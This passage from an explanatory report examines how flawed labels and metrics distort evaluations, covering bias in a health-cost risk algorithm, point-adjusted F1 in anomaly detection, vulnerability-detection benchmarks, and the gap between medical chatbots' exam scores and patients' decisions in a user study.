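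The software can do this without knowing anyone's race. A patient who had trouble getting to a specialist last year has lower past costs and fewer procedures on record, and both are good reasons to predict lower costs next year.

In the hospital's data, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant instead. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

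The same spending also reflected different kinds of care in the two groups. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Overall averages hide the shortfall. Black patients cost 12% more than white patients on average ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58% more chronic conditions.

### Three labels compared

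If the label was at fault, changing only the label should change who gets selected. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, again without race as an input. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospitalisations), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3% of patients ranked highest by each model, using data held out from training.

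| Label used for training | Total cost captured | Avoidable cost captured | Chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. The researchers describe the three models' predictive performance as notably similar, which seems to understate how well the new labels worked. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 41% more of those conditions than the cost model did, and almost as much avoidable cost. It mainly did worse on total cost, capturing 27% less. Ranking models by how well they predict cost, as the actuaries did, would therefore tend to put the model that best finds sick patients last.

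Optum then repeated the main analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

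That is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. The test somewhat favors the new label, though, because the label included health and the test measured health by counting chronic conditions. The study also did not follow patients selected by the revised score to see whether their health improved.

### Why more data would not have helped

More training data reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove this bias. In the dollar example above, a model with unlimited data would learn the $2,000 and the $1,600 exactly, and the Black patient at a given score would still be 25% sicker. Optum's data set had about 75 times as many patients as the hospital's, and the bias was still there. Nor was the problem limited to one hospital or product. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) found that models trained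 on healthcare expenses in a nationally representative survey also passed over sicker Black patients.

Adding predictors can make the problem worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used data from the Obermeyer study to train simple and complex models on future cost, then tested how well they identified patients with at least three chronic diseases. Leaving out some predictors could improve both accuracy and equity. This can happen when a predictor reflects access to care more than illness. Once a model has a patient's diagnoses, for example, the number of specialist visits may mainly show how easily the patient can see a specialist. A cost model uses that information because access predicts spending, which makes its score a worse measure of need.

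This result is in some tension with the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide that Obermeyer later wrote with colleagues. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes its advice that a model aimed at a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include." Both can be right if the playbook means that no choice of inputs removes the bias entirely. Dropping a variable may shrink the gap between spending and need, but the model is still learning to predict spending. Singh and Ramamurthy likewise reduced the disparity with simple statistical corrections, so a developer who has only cost data can still reduce it. Additional data helps most when it contains a better label, such as laboratory results or later emergency admissions.

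### Optum's reply and the limits of the new label

Optum did not dispute the numbers. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, as replying that the researchers had confirmed the model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." Healthcare Finance News quotes Optum as calling both the researchers' conclusions and the hospital's use of the model misleading. The company said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients. In a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, it said the most important was the doctor's expertise.

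The first part of the reply is correct, and it supports the central point, because a hospital trying to identify patients' needs had a score that predicted spending. Customers who treated that score as a measure of need bear some responsibility. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, which gave those customers a reason to treat it that way.

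The argument that doctors correct the score's bias is weaker, because the study found that their judgement corrected little of it, at least in this hospital. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Randomly selecting the same number of patients at each score level would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. If doctors had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level, the share would have been 26.9%.

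A better objection is that the replacement label, chronic conditions, is also an imperfect measure of need, as *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) acknowledges. A simple count gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. Patients who rarely see a doctor may also have undiagnosed illnesses. If these are more common among Black patients, the label still understates their need, and the true gap is larger than 26%.

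In the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the confidential records, *Counterfactual Prediction* finds that the error rates of cost as a proxy differed substantially between patients inside and outside the programme. One plausible reason is that enrolment raises spending, because closer supervision leads to more care. A model retrained on such data could learn that enrolled patients are costly and keep selecting people like them.

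Neither label measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Someone with six well-managed conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than someone with two that are out of control. Relabelling brings the score closer to need, but the study does not test whether patients with greater need benefit more.

### Labels under US rules in 2025 and 2026

In a letter dated 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in print, New York's financial regulator and health commissioner told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, the Star Tribune reported. Later federal rules deal more with discrimination and disclosure than with what an algorithm is trained to predict.

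Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied it expressly to "patient care decision support tools", and hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, these include tools that assess health, determine eligibility for care or recommend disease management. That description fits a score like Impact Pro. The American College of Radiology reported that hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools, but that changing priorities and a reorganisation at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had left enforcement unclear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down some of the rule's other provisions in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, and an HHS notice (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force.

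In a separate change in July 2026, HHS made cases like this one harder to pursue by ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which had covered practices with discriminatory effects, even unintentional ones. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. But Impact Pro excluded race and its bias arose from a common industry practice, so a disparity in illness at equal scores would probably not be enough by itself to prove intent.

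Disclosure rules have also weakened. From the start of 2025, developers of certified health record software had to provide "model cards" for predictive tools, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to nutrition labels. A final rule published in October 2026 removes these requirements, and those for managing the tools' risks, effective 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers that customer contracts and nondiscrimination laws may still impose duties. A hospital that wants to know what a score predicts will increasingly have to ask for that information in its contract.

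By their own accounts, some vendors have changed their approach or at least tested it. Arcadia says its score combines predicted spending with avoidable emergency visits and unplanned admissions, a combination close to the second label in the Obermeyer experiment. Milliman (2020) says it tested its own models for racial bias and that they do not use prior cost as an input. Excluding prior cost may help for the reasons given in *Kitchen Sink*, but it does not remove cost from the label.

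Hospitals can examine the label themselves. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* covers whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a statistical test that compares candidate labels before a developer builds the full model. On claims data with the same three labels as the Obermeyer experiment, the test identified the least biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the records. The test needs few enough records to run before a purchase, but it can only compare labels that the hospital already records.

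## F1 scores in anomaly and vulnerability detection

Researchers who develop detection methods usually take both the labels and the scoring rule from a shared benchmark, so a fault in either affects every paper that uses it. This happened in two fields that rank methods by F1. In anomaly detection, researchers looking for faults in sensor readings altered the detectors' output before computing F1. Researchers looking for security flaws in software used the standard formula, but their data had wrong labels and many duplicates.

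### Point adjustment

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as the temperature of a pump or the number of requests a server receives each minute. An anomaly detector looks for stretches that depart from the normal pattern, which may mean that the pump is failing or someone is attacking the server. It typically learns from normal data, gives each new point an anomaly score and flags points that score above a threshold. Benchmark labels mark every point in an anomalous stretch.

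Engineers don't need an alarm at every point in an anomaly, since one is enough to prompt someone to investigate. Xu and colleagues therefore introduced a rule called point adjustment in 2018. If a detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the evaluator counts every point in that stretch as detected. False alarms outside the stretch still count as errors. The rule became standard, and some papers reported only the adjusted F1.

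Suppose a sensor records 10,000 points, one a minute for about a week, and a fault lasts for 500 of them. A detector that flags 1% of points at random raises about 100 alarms, 5 during the fault and 95 outside it, and misses the other 495 points of the fault:

plain F1 = 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 95 + 495) = 0.017

The chance that it flags at least one of the 500 points is 1 − 0.99^500, or 0.993. When it does, the adjustment credits it with all 500:

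adjusted F1 = 2 × 500 / (2 × 500 + 95 + 0) = 0.91

A single hit now counts as 500 correct points, while a false alarm still counts as one incorrect point. Precision rises from 5% to 84%, although an engineer who checks the alarms will still find that 19 out of 20 are false.

The inflation depends on how long the anomalies last, because randomly flagging a fraction p of points catches an anomaly of L points with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. If the same 500 points form ten faults of 50 points each, flagging 1% of points at random catches each fault with probability 0.39 and gives an adjusted F1 of about 0.50. Flagging a little over 3% raises it to about 0.67, roughly the most that random flagging can achieve on such data.

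### Random scores against published methods

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared random scores with seven published deep-learning methods on the five most widely used data sets. SWaT and WADI come from scaled-down water plants, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from server machines. The last column is a baseline that uses no trained model and treats large readings as anomalous.

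| Data set | Random, adjusted F1 | Best of seven, adjusted F1 | Random, plain F1 | Best of seven, plain F1 | No model, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 | 0.781 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 | 0.353 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 | 0.239 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 | 0.229 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 | 0.494 |

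With adjustment, random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five data sets. The exception is SMD, where anomalies last 90 points on average rather than hundreds or thousands. *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) similarly found that random predictions came out ahead in almost all comparisons on SWaT, WADI and SMD under adjustment, but not under plain F1.

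The plain F1 scores are also poor. Kim and colleagues gave every method the threshold that maximised its score, which for random scores means flagging every point. On SMAP, where 12.8% of points are anomalous, flagging every point gives an F1 of 2 × 0.128 / 1.128 = 0.227, the same as the figure for random scores. On MSL, the best published method scores only 0.027 more than flagging every point, and less than a baseline that uses no model. Only GDN beat the untrained baselines with any consistency. Kim and colleagues write that it did so on all five data sets, but by their own results it fell short on MSL.

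Some of the older methods might have scored slightly higher if their developers had tuned them. Those developers had never reported plain F1 on MSL, SMAP or SMD, so Kim and colleagues had to rerun the methods themselves. Better tuning wouldn't change the result for random scores, which needed only a threshold.

### When one alarm is enough

The reasoning behind point adjustment has some merit. Suppose another detector raises one alarm in the first minute of the 500-minute fault and no false alarms all week. This detector does nearly everything an engineer could want, but it gets a lower plain F1 score than random flagging because it misses 499 of the fault's 500 points.

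| | Random, 1% of points | One alarm as the fault begins | Every point flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain F1 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| Adjusted F1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.095 |
| Composite F-score | 0.095 | 1.00 | 0.095 |

The composite F-score calculates recall over incidents and precision over the original, unadjusted points. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends it when one warning during an anomaly is enough. This metric gives the useful detector a perfect score and scores random flagging the same as flagging everything. The defence of point adjustment is therefore a good argument for counting incidents when measuring recall, but not for inflating the number of correct alarms when measuring precision.

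Even the composite score gives a late alarm as much credit as an early one. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, describe a weakening pump that spoils a batch every night for ten nights. Detecting the fault on the first night saves ten batches, while detecting it only on the last saves one. Some evaluators therefore credit a detector only if it flags one of the first k points of an anomaly. With k = 10, the random detector in the example would succeed less than 10% of the time. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) instead reduces the credit as the delay grows.

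*Training-Free Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2024) also defends adjustment, calling it essential for a valid comparison on data with long anomaly labels while conceding that it has inherent flaws. Long labels often include stretches that look normal (Kim and colleagues show examples from SWaT), and a detector that correctly leaves those points unflagged loses recall. This is a reason to distrust plain F1 on those data sets, but it doesn't make adjusted F1 any better at telling a working detector from a random one. One alarm per incident is a fair standard when each labelled stretch is a single incident and a late alarm is still useful, as long as the evaluator counts false alarms against the alarms actually raised.

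### Replacement measures

Kim and colleagues proposed a small change called PA%K, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected only if the detector flags more than K% of its points. K = 0 gives the old rule and K = 100 gives plain F1. A detector that flags 1% of points at random flags about 1% of a long stretch, so even K = 20 keeps the whole stretch from being counted as detected. Averaging the F1 score over all values of K avoids having to choose one. On SWaT, this average was 0.88 for a trained model and 0.41 for random scores, although the random scores had the higher F1 under the old rule.

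Range-based precision and recall, which Tatbul and colleagues introduced in 2018, treat each stretch as one unit. Recall for a true stretch depends on whether the detector finds it at all and how much of it the detector covers, and the evaluator can give more weight to its beginning. Precision works the same way over the stretches the detector flags. This stops one long anomaly from outweighing many short ones. It also keeps the random detector from scoring well, because each of its isolated flags counts as a separate prediction. About 95% of those flags are wrong, so its F1 cannot exceed about 0.10 even with perfect recall.

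Both of these measures still require a threshold, and a slightly mistimed alarm can lose credit. The volume under the surface (VUS) addresses both problems. It gives each labeled stretch a margin in which the label falls gradually from 1 to 0, so an alarm just outside the stretch earns partial credit. VUS-PR averages the area under the precision-recall curve over many margin widths, and VUS-ROC does the same with the ROC curve. Each curve covers every threshold, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one.

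Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random detectors could exploit the replacement measures on 250 series. With one attempt, a random detector came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of series under any measure. When the test kept only the best of 41 attempts, as a researcher might by trying many random seeds and reporting the best one, random scores came that close on 60% of series under VUS-ROC but only 8% under VUS-PR. When anomalies are rare, the ROC area of a random score varies widely around 0.5 and can reach 0.9 by luck, while its precision-recall area stays close to the base rate. Lyu compared against only six simple detectors, and stronger ones might have made all the measures look harder to exploit.

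### Flawed data sets and TSB-AD

Scores on a flawed test set are unreliable, even with a better formula. Wu and Keogh found that most series in the popular data sets were too easy, had too many anomalies, were mislabeled, or had anomalies near the end because a machine was recorded until it failed. In some NASA series, more than half of the test data is a single anomaly. In one Yahoo series, the labels mark one part of a flat line as anomalous and the rest as normal.

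Wu and Keogh's best-known result is that a single line of code, which compares each jump between neighbouring points with a limit, solves 316 of the 367 series (86%) in the Yahoo benchmark. They searched for constants that worked on each series, so 86% is not what an automatic detector would score on new data. But the result still suggests that a deep network's high score on these series is weak evidence that the network was needed.

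Wu and Keogh's own archive has exactly one anomaly per series, and a detector only has to locate it. This makes scoring simple, but it doesn't test whether a detector avoids false alarms while a machine is healthy, which they say evaluators should measure separately. *PaAno* (2026) lists the restriction to a single anomaly among the unrealistic features of older benchmarks.

In 2024 Liu and Paparrizos released a larger replacement, TSB-AD. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes it as 1,070 curated series from 40 data sets, with separate files for tuning a method and for the final test. Its curators removed series with labelling errors, biases or too little context, but they kept many easy ones. According to *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025), they kept 259 of Yahoo's 367 series. The one-line solutions had failed on only 51 of the 367, so at least 208 of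 the 259 can be solved with one line of code.

TSB-AD does not use point adjustment, and Lyu reports that it recommends VUS-PR as the main measure. *RATFM* (2025) rejects adjusted F1 in favour of plain F1 and both VUS measures, while *PaAno* and its successor *PaAno+* (2026) use TSB-AD without adjustment. These papers chose the stricter practice, so they don't show how many others still use point adjustment. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* finds it still unclear which methods perform best and attributes this largely to flawed evaluation.

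### PrimeVul: an F1 of 68% falls to 3%

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example to crash a program or run commands on someone else's computer. In most research on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning, a model takes one function, a named block of code that does a particular job, and predicts whether it is vulnerable. Researchers compute F1 for this task in the ordinary way.

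The labels usually come from commits, the saved changes developers make, that fix known flaws. The builders of a data set label the old version of every function in such a commit as vulnerable. But a fix often changes functions that were not vulnerable. If it adds a size limit to one function, for example, the developers may have to edit every function that calls it. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, one of the most popular data sets, are actually vulnerable. It also reports that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had an exact copy in the training set.

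Ding and colleagues' data set, PrimeVul, labels a function as vulnerable only if it is the only function the fix changed or if the official description of the flaw points to it. Manual checks found that 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. Ding and colleagues also removed the copies and tested models only on code newer than their training data. The table shows the results for StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters.

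| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% |

Accuracy barely moved, and a model that labeled every function safe would have reached 97.3% on PrimeVul. The drop in F1 to 3% is partly the result of training on bad labels, so the fairer comparison is between 68% and 18%. PrimeVul also has fewer vulnerable functions, about 2.7% of the test set against 4.5% in BigVul. If only that had changed, and the model's recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, F1 would have fallen only to about 57%. The rest of the drop comes from the better labels, the removal of duplicates and the newer code, but the study does not separate their effects.

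Ding and colleagues also measured the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when it may wrongly flag at most 0.5% of safe ones. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, missed 89.6%. On the test set, that means finding about 72 of 695 vulnerable functions, with up to 126 false alarms.

The hardest test in Ding and colleagues' paper pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, and a model has to classify both correctly. GPT-4 did so for 12.9% of pairs when prompted to reason step by step, while random guessing achieved 22.7%. Ding and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which is slightly unfair. GPT-4 labeled both versions vulnerable in 54% of pairs, which limited how many it could get right. But it reversed the labels in only 8.3% of pairs, fewer than it got right, so it had some ability to tell the vulnerable version from the repaired one.

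F1 can hide the fact that a model flags everything. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o had an F1 of 66% on JitVul, another benchmark of pairs, but classified only 1% of the pairs correctly. Half the code in such a test is vulnerable, so a model that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%.

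### Judging a function without its context

Correct labels may not be enough if a function's code alone doesn't show whether it is vulnerable. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that judging a function on its own may be "asking an impossible question." Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) tested how often this is true in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. One of their examples is a function that divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. The same code is vulnerable if that number can be zero, because an attacker can then crash the program, and safe if every caller rules out zero first.

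Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable in three popular data sets. They confirmed that 151 were vulnerable, but none of those could be identified as vulnerable without looking at other code. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, the researchers could construct a plausible program in which the function would be vulnerable. Yet 88% of 81 papers published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024 defined vulnerability detection as judging single functions.

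Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word appeared in a function, ignoring the order of the code. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published method, and 0.62 on Devign, compared with 0.68. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, compared with 0.48, so word counts are not enough on every data set. The experiment doesn't prove that the published models relied on word counts, but it shows that they could have scored nearly as well that way on BigVul and Devign.

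A function's code does provide some evidence of whether it is vulnerable. Code that copies data without checking its length is more likely to be vulnerable than code that checks, and a reviewer with limited time would want to see it first. Ranking functions by suspicion is therefore a reasonable use for a model, but saying that a model can do this is a weaker claim than saying it can detect vulnerabilities. A benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong also doesn't test ranking well.

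### Current models with the whole program

Newer systems can look up the missing context. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) gave language models search tools and access to the full code of each project. One agent, a model working in many steps, lists suspicious statements. Another traces where the data comes from and confirms or rejects each statement. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the system classified 42.0% of 200 PrimeVul pairs correctly, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier method.

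This is progress, but the lead is uncertain. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, and the earlier method was run on all 435. The scoring rule affects the result even more. The same system scored 75.5% under an earlier study's more lenient rule, which also requires a correct explanation. Opus 5.5 also drafted the reference answers for the vulnerable statements. The researchers checked them all by hand but changed the answers for only six functions, so the answers may still favour that model slightly.

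False alarms remain the main weakness. The four models in the study confirmed a flaw in 23% to 61% of the repaired functions. The best precision was 31.5%, so more than two in three confirmed statements were wrong by the study's count. Some of these may be real but unreported flaws, because repairing one known flaw doesn't guarantee that the rest of the function is safe.

A system called Phoenix has a much higher published score, with 64.4% of PrimeVul pairs correct using small models. But Pinzger and colleagues point out that it first writes a specification from both versions of the function, the description of the flaw and the developers' note on the fix. The input therefore contains the answer, so the score is little evidence of how well Phoenix would find undiscovered flaws.

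*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) compared three recent models under two review strategies. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws under the first strategy and 61% under the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 32% to 71%. The top-ranked model therefore changed with the strategy, although neither gap between these two models was statistically significant. Such discovery rates measure recall, so a buyer would also need to know how many false alarms came with them.

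Function-level tests are still common. *AEGIS* (2026) evaluates a new detector on PrimeVul and calls it the most rigorous benchmark of its kind, which may be true among tests of single functions. *VulnGym* (2026) instead gives an agent a whole repository and asks for the flaw's location, its cause and the steps that lead to it. *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) proposes inserting flaws into working programs, each with an executable proof that it can be triggered. Such a proof shows that a reported flaw is real without relying on anyone's label. But failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that the code is safe, so false alarms will remain harder to count than correct detections.

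## Medical chatbots: exam scores and patients' decisions

A medical chatbot has to get its information from the patient, who may not know which symptoms matter. The patient then has to understand the reply and decide whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. Helping the patient decide well is a large part of the chatbot's purpose, but the usual medical benchmarks give the model a complete description of the case and score only its answer.

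### Licensing questions and HealthBench

MedQA, the most widely used benchmark of medical question answering, consists of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. It is scored by the percentage of correct answers, and a human candidate needs about 60% to pass. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' exam scores as nearly perfect. Scores that high make it hard to distinguish one model from another. The health section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, the company's own test of open-ended conversations, but no exam score.

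OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It contains 5,000 realistic scenarios and about 48,000 grading criteria, and another language model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers. In a hypothetical rubric for a question about chest pain, an answer might earn points for telling the user to call an ambulance and for asking how long the pain has lasted, and lose points for suggesting an antacid without a warning. Because the score is based on points, a 58 doesn't mean 58% of the answers are right.

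GPT-6 Astra scores 58.3 on HealthBench and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses of a chatbot, by the figures that OpenAI corrected on 22 September 2026. The earlier GPT-5.5 scores 56.5 and 51.8. These figures include an adjustment for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion:

adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (average characters − 2,000) / 500

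On HealthBench the penalty is 2.99 points. Astra's answers average 1,760 characters, and the adjustment raises its score from 56.9 to 58.3. Answers from a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, average 2,285 characters, and its score falls from 58.7 to 57.0. The penalty therefore reverses the order of the two models. Some adjustment is reasonable, since padding doesn't help a patient, but the formula doesn't distinguish padding from useful explanation.

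OpenAI also believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, beyond which score differences are weak evidence of differences in answer quality. It recommends HealthBench Professional to measure further progress, partly because gains there have better predicted gains on its other internal tests, which also test only the model's answers.

Doctors have also rated chatbots' answers favourably. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors wrote replies to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors rated the replies of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the human ones. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and the panel judged the text without assessing what patients did after reading it. Patients may also struggle to follow answers that doctors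 rate highly. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the ChatGPT answers that doctors rated as more complete and accurate were harder for laypeople to understand, although only five doctors and ten laypeople took part.

### 1,298 people and ten scenarios

Bean and colleagues tested what happens when members of the public use the models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key.

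Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

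| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Chose the best place to seek care** | | | |
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
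| Participant's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group was significantly better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the participants with a chatbot, which implies that the control group's success rate was a little under half. The groups did not differ significantly in deciding where to seek care. About 43% of all answers to that question were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

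Bean and colleagues are blunter in a public summary than in the paper, telling people they are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support this for naming a condition, but not for deciding where to seek care. That decision usually matters more, because someone with a brain haemorrhage can be treated at an emergency department without knowing the diagnosis beforehand.

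Participants who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, so a survey of their opinions would have been misleading.

### What the transcripts show

The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary facts. One person with the gallstones scenario, for example, didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

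The models also made mistakes. Some added wrong suggestions to a correct answer or focused on an unimportant detail in the user's message. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In the most alarming example, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. This helps explain the different answers, which Bean and colleagues present as inconsistency. It doesn't excuse the first answer, because GPT-4o could have replied with a question about how the headache began.

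Even when the models suggested the right condition, participants often failed to choose it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Suggestions picked at random would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants had little success telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

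### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions to test whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. The models mostly reached the human pass mark, but their accuracy on the questions about a condition was largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

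Simulated patients are a cheaper alternative to human participants. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, instructing it to use lay language and keep its messages short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best place to seek care in 57.3%, doing better than real people on both.

The simulated scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. If real scores had risen point for point with simulated ones, the slope of the line relating them would be 1. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model, for where to seek care, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest relationship, but none of them comes close to 1.

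*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests some reasons for such failures. Benchmarks usually supply complete histories assembled by experts and use patient-actors who disclose everything, though real patients often leave things out. Benchmarks also usually give a missed emergency no more weight than a false alarm.

### Older models and acted scenarios

The three models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant asks for necessary context more reliably than its older models and doctors do. If that holds in ordinary use, it would address one of the main problems in the transcripts, and repeating the experiment with current models could well give better results. More medical knowledge alone would probably not be enough, because the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition in 95% of cases.

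The participants were also acting, so they felt no pain or fear and could describe only the symptoms in the scenario. Bean and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that results might differ for rare conditions. The percentages therefore may not show how well real patients would do. But the control group acted out the same scenarios, so acting alone doesn't explain why people with a chatbot were worse at naming conditions.

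### The shares of the model, the user and the interface

The models' lack of knowledge explains very little of the participants' failure to name a relevant condition. When given the full scenario, the models missed 5% of cases on average. In conversation, they failed to mention a relevant condition in about 31% of cases, an increase of 26 percentage points. The share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

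Users were only partly to blame for the 60-point loss. The first loss reflects both what they left out and what the models failed to ask. The second reflects their choices from lists in which two out of three suggestions were wrong. As a rough check, when GPT-4o played the patient, success still fell from 95% to 61%, so more than half of the loss occurred without a human user. The scoring may account for some of the rest, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, which favours longer lists than the participants gave.

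For where to seek care, by contrast, most of the shortfall came from the models' medical judgement. The models alone were wrong in 44% of cases, and the participants' success rate was only about 13 percentage points lower than the models'.

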